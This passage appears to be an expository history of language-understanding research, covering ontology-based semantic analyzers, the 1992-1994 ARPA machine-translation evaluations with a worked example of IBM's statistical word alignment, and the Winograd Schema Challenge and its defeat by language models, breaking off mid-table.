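The group's other main argument is that its programs' conclusions can be explained. Mahesh and colleagues complained that statistical methods could not provide reasons for the meanings they selected. In the squirrel example, anyone can find the constraint that ruled out the "crazy person" meaning. Longer chains of choices are harder to follow. In *Applying Deep Language Understanding to Open Text*, McShane, Beale and Nirenburg (2019) report that "I almost never talk about it" produced 50 candidate representations, with scores from −22 to 22.9. The highest-scoring one was correct, but they concede that the analysis can sometimes "defy complete explanation", even though people can inspect nearly every part of the program.

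### How well the analyzer has done

In 1997, 2004 and 2008, the group measured how well its systems chose word senses. Mahesh and colleagues reported the 1997 figures for Mikrokosmos. Nirenburg, Beale and McShane reported the later figures for its successor, OntoSem, in *Evaluating the Performance of the OntoSem Semantic Analyzer* (2004) and *Baseline Evaluation of WSD and Semantic Dependency in OntoSem* (2008).

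| Test | Words scored | Right sense chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1997, four texts also used to build the lexicon and ontology | 191 | 171 (90%) |
| 1997, one new text | 26 | 23 (88%) |
| 2004, 204 words of text | 111 | 63 (57%) |
| 2004, same text, with parsing errors corrected by hand | 113 | 98 (87%) |
| 2008, seven texts | 605 | 413 (68%) |

Mahesh and colleagues reported 97 per cent accuracy. That figure includes all nouns, verbs and other content words, most of which had only one sense in the lexicon, so the table counts only the ambiguous ones. A small lexicon also makes the task easier. When the researchers added 40 senses to about 30 words, accuracy fell by 3.6 per cent.

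The 2004 test also scored a simple baseline that always chose the first sense listed for the right part of speech. The baseline got 59 words right, and the full analyzer got 63. Correcting the parser's mistakes raised the analyzer's score to 98. The ontology's constraints can evidently help a lot in choosing the right sense, provided the program parses the sentence correctly.

In 2008 the group prepared for the test by adding the 36 words missing from the lexicon. People made the answer key by correcting the analyzer's own output, because writing representations from scratch would have taken too much work. Even so, a 25-word sentence took about 40 minutes. This method probably favored the analyzer, since a person checking its output may let a doubtful choice stand. The analyzer also had to work out how the concepts in a sentence were connected, such as who did what to whom, and got 225 of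 410 connections right, or 55 per cent.

These tests were small, and the group did not run a statistical program on the same text in any of them. The 2019 trial used literary and journalistic text that the system had not been prepared for, but McShane and colleagues inspected only promising outputs and gave no overall score. The analyzer picked the right one of 54 senses of "go" in "I went into the bathroom". It misinterpreted "You miss the point" and "The Knicks can live with that" because its lexicon lacked these idioms. It could not detect the gap, so it combined the meanings of the separate words and assigned high confidence to the result.

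They estimated that the lexicon, with about 30,000 senses, would have to be around ten times larger for basic coverage of ordinary text. They thought this would take no more labour than some well-known projects to label texts. McShane had written two years earlier that "knowledge engineering is just work". But the ontology, which had grown from about 5,000 concepts in 1997 to 9,000 in 2008, still had about 9,000 in 2019. The lack of growth may be due to a lack of money, as McShane's complaint about funding suggests, or to the difficulty of the task, and the figures don't show which.

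### Wilks's objection

Yorick Wilks, a British computer scientist, had long worked on symbolic programs for analyzing meaning and co-wrote *Lexicons in the MikroKosmos Project* (1996) with Nirenburg, Beale and others. McShane quotes him as an ally because he denied that knowledge-based methods had ever been properly tested. But he thought the builders of formal ontologies misunderstood their own terms.

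According to Wilks (2008), in *The Semantic Web*, ontological semantics assumes that terms such as INGEST "merely look like English words" and are in fact formal objects. Words are vague and ambiguous and acquire new senses as people use them, while formal objects are supposed to have none of these traits. Wilks replied that people can interpret and use such terms only through ordinary language, so the terms keep the traits of words. He pointed to Cyc, whose predicates no longer meant what the coders had intended 20 years before.

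The problem also occurs in science. FlyBase, a database of fruit-fly genetics, gives each gene an identifier and links it to a stretch of DNA. As researchers learn more, the stretch linked to an identifier changes, sometimes several times in a decade. Biologists know this and keep using the same name.

If arbitrary codes replaced the labels, the program would reason as before, but its staff could not add an entry until someone explained, in English or another language, what each code stood for. Wilks was concerned with this dependence on the people who build and use an ontology, which is a different worry from Harnad's about grounding.

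Nirenburg's group argued that the ontology's concepts differ from English words. English uses "virus" for both an organism and a piece of software, while the ontology has separate concepts, VIRUS-DISEASE and COMPUTER-VIRUS. How the program uses a concept also depends on the properties attached to it, not on what its name suggests. ESOPHAGUS, for instance, is an organ in the trunk of the body, about 24 centimetres long, that lies between the pharynx and the stomach and is used for swallowing. The analyzer represents "authorize" in "He asked the UN to authorize the war" as ACCEPT. Nirenburg and colleagues warn in the 2004 paper that this is not the English word "accept". The concept's definition begins "To agree to carry out an action".

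Nirenburg, McShane and Beale (2003), in *Operative Strategies in Ontological Semantics*, write that no ontology is "the correct one" and that they simplify on purpose. For example, they represent "about" in "travel about Europe" as INSIDE-OF, which loses the suggestion of visiting many places. Someone can add this distinction if an application needs it.

In *The "Fodor"-FODOR fallacy bites back*, Wilks criticized theories that explain a word with an empty symbol, often the word itself in different type. A concept with a dozen properties isn't empty, so the answer deals with part of the objection. But the ACCEPT example also supports Wilks. The definition is in English and ends with "etc.", and when the UN authorizes a war, it may only be permitting others to fight, without agreeing to carry out anything itself. Whoever linked "authorize" to ACCEPT had to judge the definition close enough,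 and a colleague might have decided differently. Separating the senses of "virus" does not prevent such differences in judgment. The resulting drift probably matters little to a single team describing a few medical procedures, but it is a serious problem for a store of general knowledge that many people maintain for decades.

### Getting the knowledge from text

Wilks's own remedy was to derive ontologies from large collections of text, so that the terms would get their meaning from recorded use. He compared this with the history of grammars, where the rules linguists wrote from intuition were never much use to parsers and rules derived from text worked better.

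Nirenburg's group also had programs that learned from text, but these started from the hand-built ontology. In the 2019 trial, the lexicon lacked the noun "uncle", which appeared in the sentence "The uncle said something to him". In the ontology, only humans can say things, so the analyzer recorded that an uncle is a HUMAN. Lenat had hoped that Cyc would learn in this way. The analyzer's conclusion was correct but left out that an uncle is a parent's brother. A language model can supply that definition at once, so such models are an obvious source of draft entries for a lexicon or ontology.

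The group now favors combining machine learning with knowledge-based processing. *Agents in the Long Game of AI* (McShane, Nirenburg and English, 2024) presents agents that use both, and emphasizes agents that can explain themselves and that people can trust. In *Metacognition in Content-Centric Computational Cognitive C4 Modeling* (2025), Nirenburg, McShane and Oruganti still hold that an agent must interpret and store large amounts of information about the world, itself and other agents. They add that this requires metacognition, the ability to reason about one's own thinking.

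## The machine translation contest of 1992 to 1994

Pangloss, the translation project from which Mikrokosmos grew, competed with a statistical system, although the tests of Nirenburg's analyzer had included none. In 1991 the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, also known as DARPA) began to fund three systems that translated into English by different methods. IBM's Candide translated French and learned from the statistics of text. Pangloss translated Spanish using grammars and an ontology. Dragon Systems' Lingstat translated Japanese and combined the two approaches.

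A contractor, PRC, tested the three systems about every eight months alongside commercial systems and human translators. PRC's John White said in a talk, *The DARPA Methodology* (White, 1992), that the tests were meant to measure each system's progress and, as far as possible, the relative merits of the approaches.

### Choosing the most probable sentence

IBM's researchers set out their method in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990). The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested something similar in 1949. The IBM researchers thought his idea had failed to catch on because computers were too slow and too little text was machine-readable.

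Their program treats every English sentence e as a possible translation of a French sentence f, and looks for the one with the highest probability given f. By Bayes' theorem,

P(e given f) = P(e) × P(f given e) / P(f).

P(f) is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it and choose the e that maximizes P(e) × P(f given e). This is called the noisy-channel formula because the engineers imagined that someone had written the sentence in English and a noisy channel had turned it into French. The program tries to recover the English original.

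The formula uses two models. A language model estimates P(e), which is how likely e is as a piece of English, and engineers can train it on any English text. A translation model estimates P(f given e), which is how well the words of f match those of e. The simplest translation model ignores word order, so it scores "the house" and "house the" equally as sources for "la maison", but the language model gives "the house" a higher probability.

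Brown and colleagues tested how much a language model could do by itself. They split 38 short English sentences into separate words and used the model to put each set back in order. It restored 24 sentences exactly and another eight with their meaning intact. In one of the six failures, a sentence saying that research has two missions in our organization became "In our missions research organization has two".

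Their model predicted each word from the two before it, and so did Candide's. Such a model relies on counts of three-word sequences, but many sequences are rare or missing in the training text. According to Berger, Brown and colleagues (1994), in *The Candide System for Machine Translation*, the training text contained about 75 million different three-word sequences, of which 54 million occurred only once. Candide therefore combined these counts with counts of word pairs and single words, which are less often missing.

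### Learning word translations from sentence pairs

To train the translation model, IBM needed sentences in both languages. Canada's parliament publishes its proceedings in French and English, and by 1994 the team was using 2.2 million sentence pairs, mostly from this source. The pairs don't show which word translates which. The program has to work that out, and an invented collection of two pairs is enough to show how:

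- the house / la maison
- the flower / la fleur

The program starts by giving each of the three French words a probability of 1/3 as the translation of any English word. In every round, it divides each French word among the English words in the same pair, in proportion to the current probabilities. It then adds up the shares each English word has received and turns them into new probabilities.

In the first round all the probabilities are equal, so each French word is split evenly between the two English words in its pair. "The" receives half of "la" from each pair, half of "maison" and half of "fleur", a total of two words. "La" accounts for one of the two, so the probability of "la" given "the" rises to 1/2, while "maison" and "fleur" fall to 1/4 each. "House" receives half of "la" and half of "maison", so each gets a probability of 1/2.

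In the second round, "la" is still split evenly. But "maison" now has a probability of 1/2 given "house" and only 1/4 given "the", so "house" gets two thirds of it and "the" gets one third. The same happens with "fleur". So "the" receives one whole "la", a third of "maison" and a third of "fleur", or 5/3 in total, and the probability of "la" given "the" becomes 1 ÷ 5/3 = 0.6.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
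|---|---|---|---|
| "la" given "the" | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.60 |
| "maison" given "the" | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.20 |
| "la" given "house" | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.43 |
| "maison" given "house" | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.57 |

Further rounds push the probabilities of "la" given "the" and "maison" given "house" towards 1. The second pair doesn't mention houses, but it helps the program find the word for "house" by showing that "la" goes with "the". Nobody has given the program any facts about houses or flowers, or any rules of French grammar.

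The procedure also worked on real text. Starting with uniform probabilities and using 40,000 sentence pairs, Brown and colleagues obtained probabilities of 0.610 for "le" and 0.178 for "la" as translations of "the". They also estimated how many French words each English word produces, and found that "not" usually produces two, most often "ne" and "pas". When a small version of the system translated 73 new sentences from the parliament, 48 per cent of the results were reasonable translations, though only 5 per cent matched the official translation exactly.

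### Pangloss and Lingstat

One argument for systems like Pangloss is that grammar alone can't settle what some sentences mean. In *Session 4*, Hovy (1994) gives the example "the chair called for order", which a program might translate as if a stool had called for a command. Pangloss was meant to avoid such errors by translating through concepts, as Mikrokosmos did, with constraints that would rule out the stool. A language-independent notation for concepts is called an interlingua, and it also saves work as languages are added. Ten languages need only ten links to an interlingua, whereas translating directly would require a separate set of rules for each of the 45 pairs.

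*PANGLOSS* (Carbonell, Farwell and colleagues, 1994) describes an interlingua whose terms came from an ontology of about 80,000 concepts. Three universities shared the work, which included a Spanish analyzer and a large English grammar. The team originally planned a system that would ask a human assistant for help with ambiguous sentences and gradually need less help.

Lingstat helped users with limited Japanese compose English translations. It split the text into words, analyzed the grammar and rearranged the words into English order. These are the steps of a symbolic system, but each step used knowledge gathered by statistical methods.

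### The tests of 1992 and 1993

The three systems worked from different languages. To give them the same material in the first test, PRC had professionals translate 12 Wall Street Journal articles on company mergers into French, Spanish and Japanese. The systems translated them back into English, and people who didn't know those languages answered multiple-choice questions about the results. Even readers of the original articles made 13 mistakes, about one per article. Panels of professional translators also graded the systems' output, including translations of articles first written in the three languages. Their method was similar to the one the US government uses to grade human translators.

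PRC soon gave up both methods. A mistake in a back-translated article might be the fault of the professional who had put it into French, as White, O'Connell and O'Mara, in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, acknowledge. The panels were hard to recruit and struggled to agree. PRC kept the comprehension questions, but used them on articles originally written in the foreign languages, and replaced the panels with ratings by ordinary English speakers:

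- **Fluency:** raters saw only the translation and judged on a scale from 1 to 5 whether each sentence was good English.
- **Adequacy:** raters compared the translation with an expert's version, which PRC had divided into fragments of about 11 words, and judged from 1 to 5 how much of each fragment's meaning was present.

White, O'Connell and Carlson, in *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tried such ratings on some of the 1992 output and found that they took less time and separated the systems more clearly. In these ratings, Candide's unedited 1992 output scored 0.511 for fluency and 0.575 for adequacy. Systran, a widely used commercial system, scored 0.466 for fluency and 0.686 for adequacy.

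In 1993 each team received 22 news articles in its language. The table gives scores out of 1 and is based on White and O'Connell's *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* and on Berger and colleagues. SPANAM was the Pan American Health Organization's own system, which it used daily.

| 1993 | Fluency | Adequacy | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| French: Candide, automatic | 0.580 | 0.670 | 0.729 |
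| French: Systran, automatic | 0.540 | 0.743 | 0.813 |
| French: novice translators using Candide | 0.838 | 0.850 | 0.896 |
| French: novice translators alone | 0.833 | 0.840 | |
| Spanish: Pangloss, corrected by a person | 0.712 | 0.801 | 0.833 |
| Spanish: SPANAM, automatic | 0.634 | 0.790 | 0.854 |
| Japanese: Lingstat, with a person | 0.859 | 0.707 | 0.771 |

Candide produced better English than Systran but conveyed less of the content. It was most useful as an aid to human translators. Novices who worked from its drafts took 37.5 per cent less time than those who worked without them, and their translations were no worse. In 1992, Pangloss users took about 40 per cent longer than they did by hand, but by 1993 they were about 30 per cent faster with it. Even after a person had corrected its output, Pangloss scored only slightly higher than uncorrected SPANAM on fluency and adequacy, and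 lower on comprehension. Its fully automatic version scored 0.583 for comprehension.

### The tests of 1994

PRC came to doubt the scores for people and machines working together. Some of the "novices" were better translators than others, or quicker with the software, and the testers couldn't separate the novices' contribution from the machine's. For the January 1994 test, White and colleagues gave detailed results only for systems working without human help. Thirteen commercial and institutional systems took part. Thirty raters each spent a day making an average of 769 judgments on translations of news articles, 20 in each language.

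| January 1994, automatic output | Fluency | Adequacy | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| French: XLT (commercial) | 0.554 | 0.786 | 0.851 |
| French: Candide | 0.524 | 0.638 | 0.781 |
| French: lowest score of any system | 0.339 | 0.548 | 0.684 |
| Spanish: SPANAM | 0.520 | 0.719 | 0.798 |
| Spanish: Pangloss | 0.176 | 0.377 | 0.570 |
| Japanese: Lingstat | 0.114 | 0.147 | 0.509 |

Pangloss came last in Spanish on all three measures. Candide beat several commercial products, and Systran had the lowest comprehension score in French, but XLT was ahead of Candide throughout.

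These fluency and adequacy scores look lower than those of 1993 partly because PRC changed the scale. The worst possible rating counted as 0.2 in 1993 and 0 in 1994. On the 1994 scale, Candide's 1993 scores would have been about 0.48 for fluency and 0.59 for adequacy. Candide therefore seems to have improved, though the articles and raters were different.

For the last test, in August 1994, PRC increased the number of articles to 100 per language and allowed no human assistance. According to White's *Approaches to Black Box MT Evaluation*, Candide did about as well as the mature commercial systems. Pangloss for Japanese and Lingstat for Spanish, both new, did worse.

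### How the rivals came to resemble each other

The frequent tests changed the systems being tested. Pangloss's first version was purely knowledge-based and did badly in 1992. Frederking, Nirenburg and colleagues (1994) explain in *Integrating Translations from Multiple Sources within the PANGLOSS Mark III Machine Translation* that such systems take longer to mature because they need so much knowledge, and that the agency had set its test schedule after the project began. The team therefore built a stopgap for 1993 that replaced Spanish words and phrases with English ones from glossaries and dictionaries, and it did better than the original.

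The team had intended to discard the stopgap once the knowledge-based part was ready. Instead, the January 1994 version ran both alongside a third, example-based engine, which looked for similar passages in a store of existing translations and reused them. The stopgap's glossaries had grown from 68,000 to 174,000 entries in about three months. Each engine proposed translations for stretches of the sentence and scored them, and the program chose the combination with the best average score. *Pangloss* (Nirenburg 1994) reports that the knowledge-based work still took most of the project's resources. The team was also adding a statistical language model of English, the same kind of component that Candide used.

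Candide moved the other way, adding linguistic knowledge to a statistical system. Its early version learned the pair "speaks" and "parle" separately from "speak" and "parlent". IBM's team therefore added steps that reduced verbs to their basic form, translated names and numbers by rule and made the English and French more alike. One step gave "my aunt's pen" the word order of "le stylo de ma tante". In *Candide*, DellaPietra and DellaPietra (1994) described the project's philosophy as combining statistics with "linguistic knowledge provided by human experts".

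In IBM's own tests on short sentences from the Canadian parliament, Candide translated 45 per cent correctly in 1992 and 62 per cent in 1993. The team improved the grammar, enlarged the vocabulary and added training text in the same year, so the gain can't be credited to statistics alone.

### Why the contest did not settle the dispute

Candide translated from French and Pangloss from Spanish. Candide can be compared with Systran and XLT, and Pangloss with SPANAM, but the gap between Candide's score of 0.638 and Pangloss's 0.377 may partly reflect how hard the articles were. Candide was also in its fifth year of development by 1994, while Pangloss had begun in 1991.

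Pangloss's low scores are also weak evidence about ontologies. The purely knowledge-based version of 1992 ran with a human assistant, and the later versions relied partly or wholly on glossaries, so no test measured how well the ontology could translate without help. The project's history does show that its developers couldn't make the knowledge-based engine competitive by the deadlines, which is another example of the knowledge bottleneck.

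White found that the systems with the most training did best across the whole series. White counted as training both IBM's work with its "gigantic parallel corpus" and the years people had spent refining the lexicons of Systran and SPANAM. Few other languages had a parallel corpus like the Canadian proceedings. White asked how much of the high scores came from the approach and how much from the knowledge each system had accumulated, and suggested giving every team the same sample of translated text before a test. That would have made the test fairer, but it would still have favored whichever method could use the sample fastest.

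Wilks doubted formal ontologies but did not admire IBM's statistical alternative either. He granted that it had done better than sceptics expected, but maintained in *Stone Soup and the French Room* (1994) that the purely statistical system had not equalled Systran. In *Some notes on the state of the art*, also from 1994, he added that Candide had never beaten Systran on unseen texts from outside the field it was trained on. He was right about adequacy in 1993 but overlooked fluency, where Candide was ahead in both 1992 and 1993. Candide also had the higher comprehension score in January 1994.

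Wilks also thought that the cost of collecting translated text would prevent Candide from spreading to other languages. Large collections later appeared for many widely used languages, and statistical translation spread with them. When Way wrote *A critique of Statistical Machine Translation*, the "leading paradigm" was a descendant of IBM's method that translated whole phrases instead of single words. Neural networks, which replaced it in the 2010s, did not need separate models for the two parts of IBM's formula, but they still learned from translated sentences. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, began as a translation system in 2017.

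### Whether better translation means better understanding

The statistical approach's win at translation might suggest that it had also found a way to capture meaning. An adequate translation has the same meaning as the original, and Hovy thought it obvious that producing one required some sensitivity to meaning.

The contest's results make this inference doubtful. If adequacy measured understanding, SPANAM understood Spanish much better than Pangloss, even though Pangloss had an ontology for representing what the text meant. SPANAM's advantage was a lexicon that people had refined over years of use. Fluency is even weaker evidence of understanding. Candide's language model improved the English without using the French, which may explain how Candide's translations could be more fluent than Systran's while conveying less.

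The measures of content didn't always agree either. In January 1994, Lingstat had the highest comprehension score and the lowest adequacy score of the systems translating from Japanese. Readers may have been able to answer the comprehension questions from a few correctly translated names and words.

A program can match words correctly for reasons that have little to do with what they mean, as one word translation in Brown and colleagues shows. Given "hear", their model assigned a probability of 0.992 to "bravo" and 0.005 to "entendre", the ordinary French verb. In the Canadian parliament, English speakers show approval by shouting "Hear, hear!" and French speakers by shouting "Bravo!" "Bravo" is the right translation of the shout, since both have the same communicative intent. But nothing in the model represents approval or hearing. In a French sentence about hearing a noise, the same probabilities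 would count against translating "entendre" as "hear".

Candide's training data also contained more than the form of two languages, because human translators had judged the two sentences in each pair to mean the same. Ordinary text in a single language doesn't provide such judgments, and Candide received some two million of them. But it could learn from them only that "maison" and "house" match, not what either word refers to, much like Harnad's learner, who has only a dictionary.

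Better translation is still evidence that a program has captured part of the conventional meaning of words, namely the distinctions that affect the wording in the other language. For example, "run" needs different French verbs in "run the program" and "run the race". The 1990 model could not take this difference into account, but by 1994 IBM had trained Candide to use the surrounding words when translating the 2,000 most common English words.

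Some of those distinctions depend on facts about the world. French has different words for a writing pen and an animal pen, so a translator of Lenat's sentences "The box is in the pen" and "The pen is in the box" has to choose between them. Both sentences contain the same words, so a list of nearby words doesn't help. If a program chose correctly in many unfamiliar sentences of this kind, that would be good evidence that it had acquired some knowledge of the sizes of things, however it had been built. An average score over 100 newspaper articles can't show this, because a system can score well and still get nearly all such sentences wrong.

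## The Winograd schemas, a test meant to require world knowledge

In 2010 Hector Levesque, a specialist in knowledge representation at the University of Toronto, proposed a test made up entirely of sentences that, like Lenat's two about the box and the pen, seem to take knowledge of the world to interpret. Its best-known item is a pair:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
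- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. Most readers don't notice making a choice. Trophies and suitcases can both be big or small, so readers seem to rely on knowing why one thing doesn't fit inside another. Levesque called such pairs Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published an example in 1972. In one version of Winograd's example, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and in the other because "they" advocated it.

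### How the test works

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed the schemas in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Programs entered in Turing test contests relied on jokes and evasions, and judges could disagree about the result. A schema question has two possible answers, and anyone can mark it.

The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random, so a program that guesses will average 50 per cent. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun will also average 50 per cent, because it gives the same answer for both sentences in a pair and is therefore wrong for one of them.

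"The Winograd Schema Challenge" excludes pairs that a program could solve by matching words. In "The women stopped taking pills because they were pregnant/carcinogenic," the program only has to know which word goes with women and which with pills. The paper also rejects a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because it is going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together, and replaces the racecar with a delivery truck. It calls a schema "Google-proof" if no obvious statistical test on a large collection of text would solve it.

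Such pairs are hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour. The usual version of the test has only 273 sentences.

Levesque and his co-authors thought that a program would need explicit knowledge of space, time, emotions and much else to pass the test, and they hoped it would encourage research on representing such knowledge. But they did not require programs to use this approach, and wrote that if statistics worked better, "so be it". They also dismissed Searle's Chinese room, arguing that a system that gave the right answers without understanding would probably have to be too large to fit in the universe.

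The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in a 2011 email to Davis that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one kind of sentence without addressing the problem of understanding. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) quote the email in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

### Saba's argument from missing text

The computer scientist Walid Saba went further than Levesque and argued that learning from text could never lead to understanding. In *On the Winograd Schema*, Saba (2018) starts from the observation that speakers leave out what they expect everyone to know. "John enjoyed the book" doesn't mention reading. Someone who complains that the trophy doesn't fit doesn't add that things fail to fit when they are too big or the container is too small. Lenat's team had made the same observation while building Cyc. For Saba, understanding a sentence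 means restoring this missing text.

Saba then argues that machine learning works in the opposite direction. Mathematicians have shown, for certain definitions of the terms, that a program can learn from data only if the data can be compressed, that is, if they contain regularities that allow a shorter description. But speakers have already compressed ordinary language by leaving out whatever the hearer can supply. Understanding it therefore calls for a longer description, while a learning program looks for an even shorter one. Saba's 2021 essay in The Gradient, *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding*, concludes that machine learning and language understanding are contradictory.

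This step confuses the collection of text with the sentence to be understood. If a program extracts one pattern from thousands of accounts of sofas too big for doorways and shoes too small for feet, it has compressed the collection. When it later processes the sentence about the trophy, it can use that pattern to supply what the speaker left out. A hand-written rule about fitting serves the same purpose. Ordinary text can also be compressed, since common software shrinks large English files to less than half their size.

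Saba also argues that the two versions of the trophy sentence are statistically equivalent, although their meanings differ, because "big" and "small" occur in the same contexts about equally often. He adds that a statistical program has no category of containers, so it would have to learn about suitcases, bags and briefcases separately. He estimates that it would need to be trained on some 40 million variations of the trophy sentence to handle them all.

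### The ontology Saba wants instead

Saba proposes an ontology in which everything has a type, such as food or human, and each property applies only to certain types. *Logical Semantics and Commonsense Knowledge* (2018) argues that researchers must discover this structure, not invent it. Saba's method comes from the philosopher Fred Sommers, who asked what people can sensibly say of a thing. An apple, a cake and a soup can be delicious but a Thursday can't, so the first three probably share a type. Anything that can be hungry can also be heavy, but a stone can be heavy and can't be hungry, so living things are a subtype of physical things.

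The types are also meant to help a program restore missing text. *Compositional Semantics Grounded in Commonsense Metaphysics* (2007) gives a rule for combining a noun with a property. Simplified, it works like this:

- If the noun's type falls under the type the property requires, the property applies directly.
- If the required type is the narrower one, the program narrows the noun's type to match.
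- If neither type falls under the other but a known relation links them, the program adds an object of the required type and applies the property to that.
- Otherwise the phrase makes no sense.

A waiter might say that "the loud omelet wants another beer". Only people want beer, and an omelet is food. Because people eat food, the program adds a person who is eating the omelet and infers that this person wants the beer.

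Types alone do not solve the trophy sentence, because both objects are physical and either could be too big. Saba therefore needs a further rule that if x does not fit in y, x is more plausibly the one that is too big and y the one that is too small. The hierarchy lets this one rule cover balls, laptops, bags and briefcases, but a person or program still has to supply it.

By 2023 Saba had a higher opinion of the statistical approach. *Symbolic and Language Agnostic Large Language Models* (Saba, 2023) says that decades of work on ontologies, including Cyc, faltered because it started from theories about the world, while language models succeeded by starting from how people use words. Saba wanted to do the same with symbols. In *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (Saba, 2023), he had GPT-4 fill in the blank in sentences such as "Das Kapital was a very ___ book" to find out what people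 can sensibly say of a book. Its suggestions included "influential" and "controversial". The data for the ontology thus came from a statistical model, which makes it harder to maintain that such models cannot get this kind of information from text. Neither 2023 paper tests the ontology on Winograd schemas.

### From chance to 90 per cent

The only contest based on the challenge took place at a conference in 2016. In the first round, six systems had to interpret pronouns in 60 passages from existing texts such as children's books. According to Kocijan and colleagues, the best system, a neural network trained partly on pairs of causes and effects, got 58 per cent right. Most of the others used hand-written knowledge that covered only the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones.

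A later experiment suggests that the knowledge bottleneck again held back the symbolic systems. One reasoning program solved 84.2 per cent of an extended set of 285 sentences when people analyzed the sentences and supplied the background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when a parser did the analysis. The program's logic was good enough, but it depended on people for its input.

Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, used language models instead. Their method replaces "it" with each candidate and compares two probabilities:

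- "is too big" after "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy"
- "is too big" after "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase"

The method chooses the candidate that makes "is too big" more probable. It scored 63.7 per cent, and Trinh and Le saw signs of "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge". Scores then rose quickly. The table comes from Kocijan and colleagues, except for GPT-4's score, which comes from *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025). Fine-tuning means further training on examples of the task.

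| | Original 273 sentences | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 50% |
| Trinh and Le (2018) | 63.7% | |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 70.7% | |
| BERT, fine-tuned on pronoun problems (2019) | 72.5% | |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande (2019) | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| T5, fine-tuned on WinoGrande and other tasks (2021) | | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | | 87.5% |
| People | 92.1% (on 143 items) | 94% |

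*WinoGrande* (2019), by Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues, is a much larger set. Its creators built it because they doubted that high scores on the original showed common sense. Paid online workers wrote about 44,000 sentences, with a blank in place of the pronoun. To remove hidden cues, the researchers used RoBERTa to turn each sentence into a vector and trained many simple classifiers on samples of these vectors. They discarded sentences that more than 75 per cent of the classifiers got right, which left 12,282.

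The filter often removed only one sentence of a pair. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the remaining sentences have no twin, so a cue that helps the program with one sentence may never mislead it in another. Some items are also poor. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths "because the tables/tablecloths were square", so the wording gives away the answer.

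Davis and Morgenstern, two of the three people who proposed the challenge, were among those who declared it defeated in 2022. They admitted they had been wrong to assume that a program would need common sense to interpret the pronouns just because people use it. They considered the scores little evidence of commonsense reasoning. Models that chose the right answer often could not pick out the right explanation for it.

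### Leaked answers and hidden cues

The models may have scored highly because they learned from text how objects and people behave. Alternatively, they may have seen the test sentences before or found cues that the test's designers overlooked.

The original sentences have been online for years, and many have leaked into training data. Gevers and colleagues cite counts showing that 58.2 per cent of them are in RedPajama, a large public collection of training text, and about 30 per cent are in another, the Pile. WinoGrande leaked far less. Its creators kept the answers to the final test private, so researchers usually report scores on a separate set of 1,267 sentences. Gevers and colleagues found 22 of these in RedPajama, mostly quoted in academic papers, and none in the Pile. Models trained on RedPajama did not do significantly better on the 22 than on the rest. A modest advantage could go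 undetected in such a small sample, but 22 sentences can't account for much of the total score.

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for cues by giving a fine-tuned RoBERTa damaged sentences. In one version they deleted both candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In another they kept only "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. They also scored the sentences in pairs, giving credit only if the model got both right, which lowers the score expected from guessing to 25 per cent. A program that ignores the word that differs between the two sentences would get half the sentences right but no pairs.

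| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | Original: sentences | Original: pairs | WinoGrande: sentences | WinoGrande: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 90% | 79% | 71% | 58% |
| Candidates deleted | 61% | 40% | 53% | 31% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 65% | 34% | 53% | 22% |

The original set evidently contains cues. Human annotators in an earlier study had found 37 sentences that simple associations could solve, such as one about whether to have a roof or a fallen tree "repaired". But the cues explain only part of the result, since the model solved about twice as many pairs when it had the full text. The test with the candidates deleted may also exaggerate the effect of the cues. Elazar and colleagues expected people to find such sentences unanswerable, but someone offered "trophy" and "suitcase" could use world knowledge to guess which was supposed to go into the other.

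Fine-tuning raises a different problem, because WinoGrande's 40,000 training sentences can teach facts as well as the format of the task. One of them implies that steel is harder than wood, which helps with an original schema about a steel ball and a table. Elazar and colleagues therefore tested models without fine-tuning. They replaced the pronoun with the right noun and had the model choose the missing word, as in "because the trophy is too ___". The best model, ALBERT, solved 58 per cent of the original pairs, and 55 per cent without the sentences that annotators had marked as solvable by association. On WinoGrande it solved only 21 per cent, below chance. The researchers trusted WinoGrande more because it had fewer cues, and concluded that the models had learned little common sense before fine-tuning.

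Results from larger models overturned that conclusion. GPT-3, a text-only model, scored 77.7 per cent on WinoGrande after seeing at most a few dozen examples. That is enough to show a model what the task looks like, but not to teach it about the thousands of objects and situations in the test. Most of what GPT-3 used to choose the answers must therefore have come from ordinary text.

### The same sentences, reworded

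Gevers and colleagues tested whether models could solve reworded WinoGrande sentences. They rewrote each sentence so that the blank came at the end, and removed 82 faulty items. They also rewrote 100 of the original Winograd schemas and 100 sentences from WinoGrande's private test, which they had to label themselves. The table gives the results for some of the largest models.

| | WinoGrande: original → reworded | Winograd schemas: original → reworded |
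|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 78% → 70% | 88% → 66% |
| LLaMA 1 65B | 77% → 67% | 91% → 68% |
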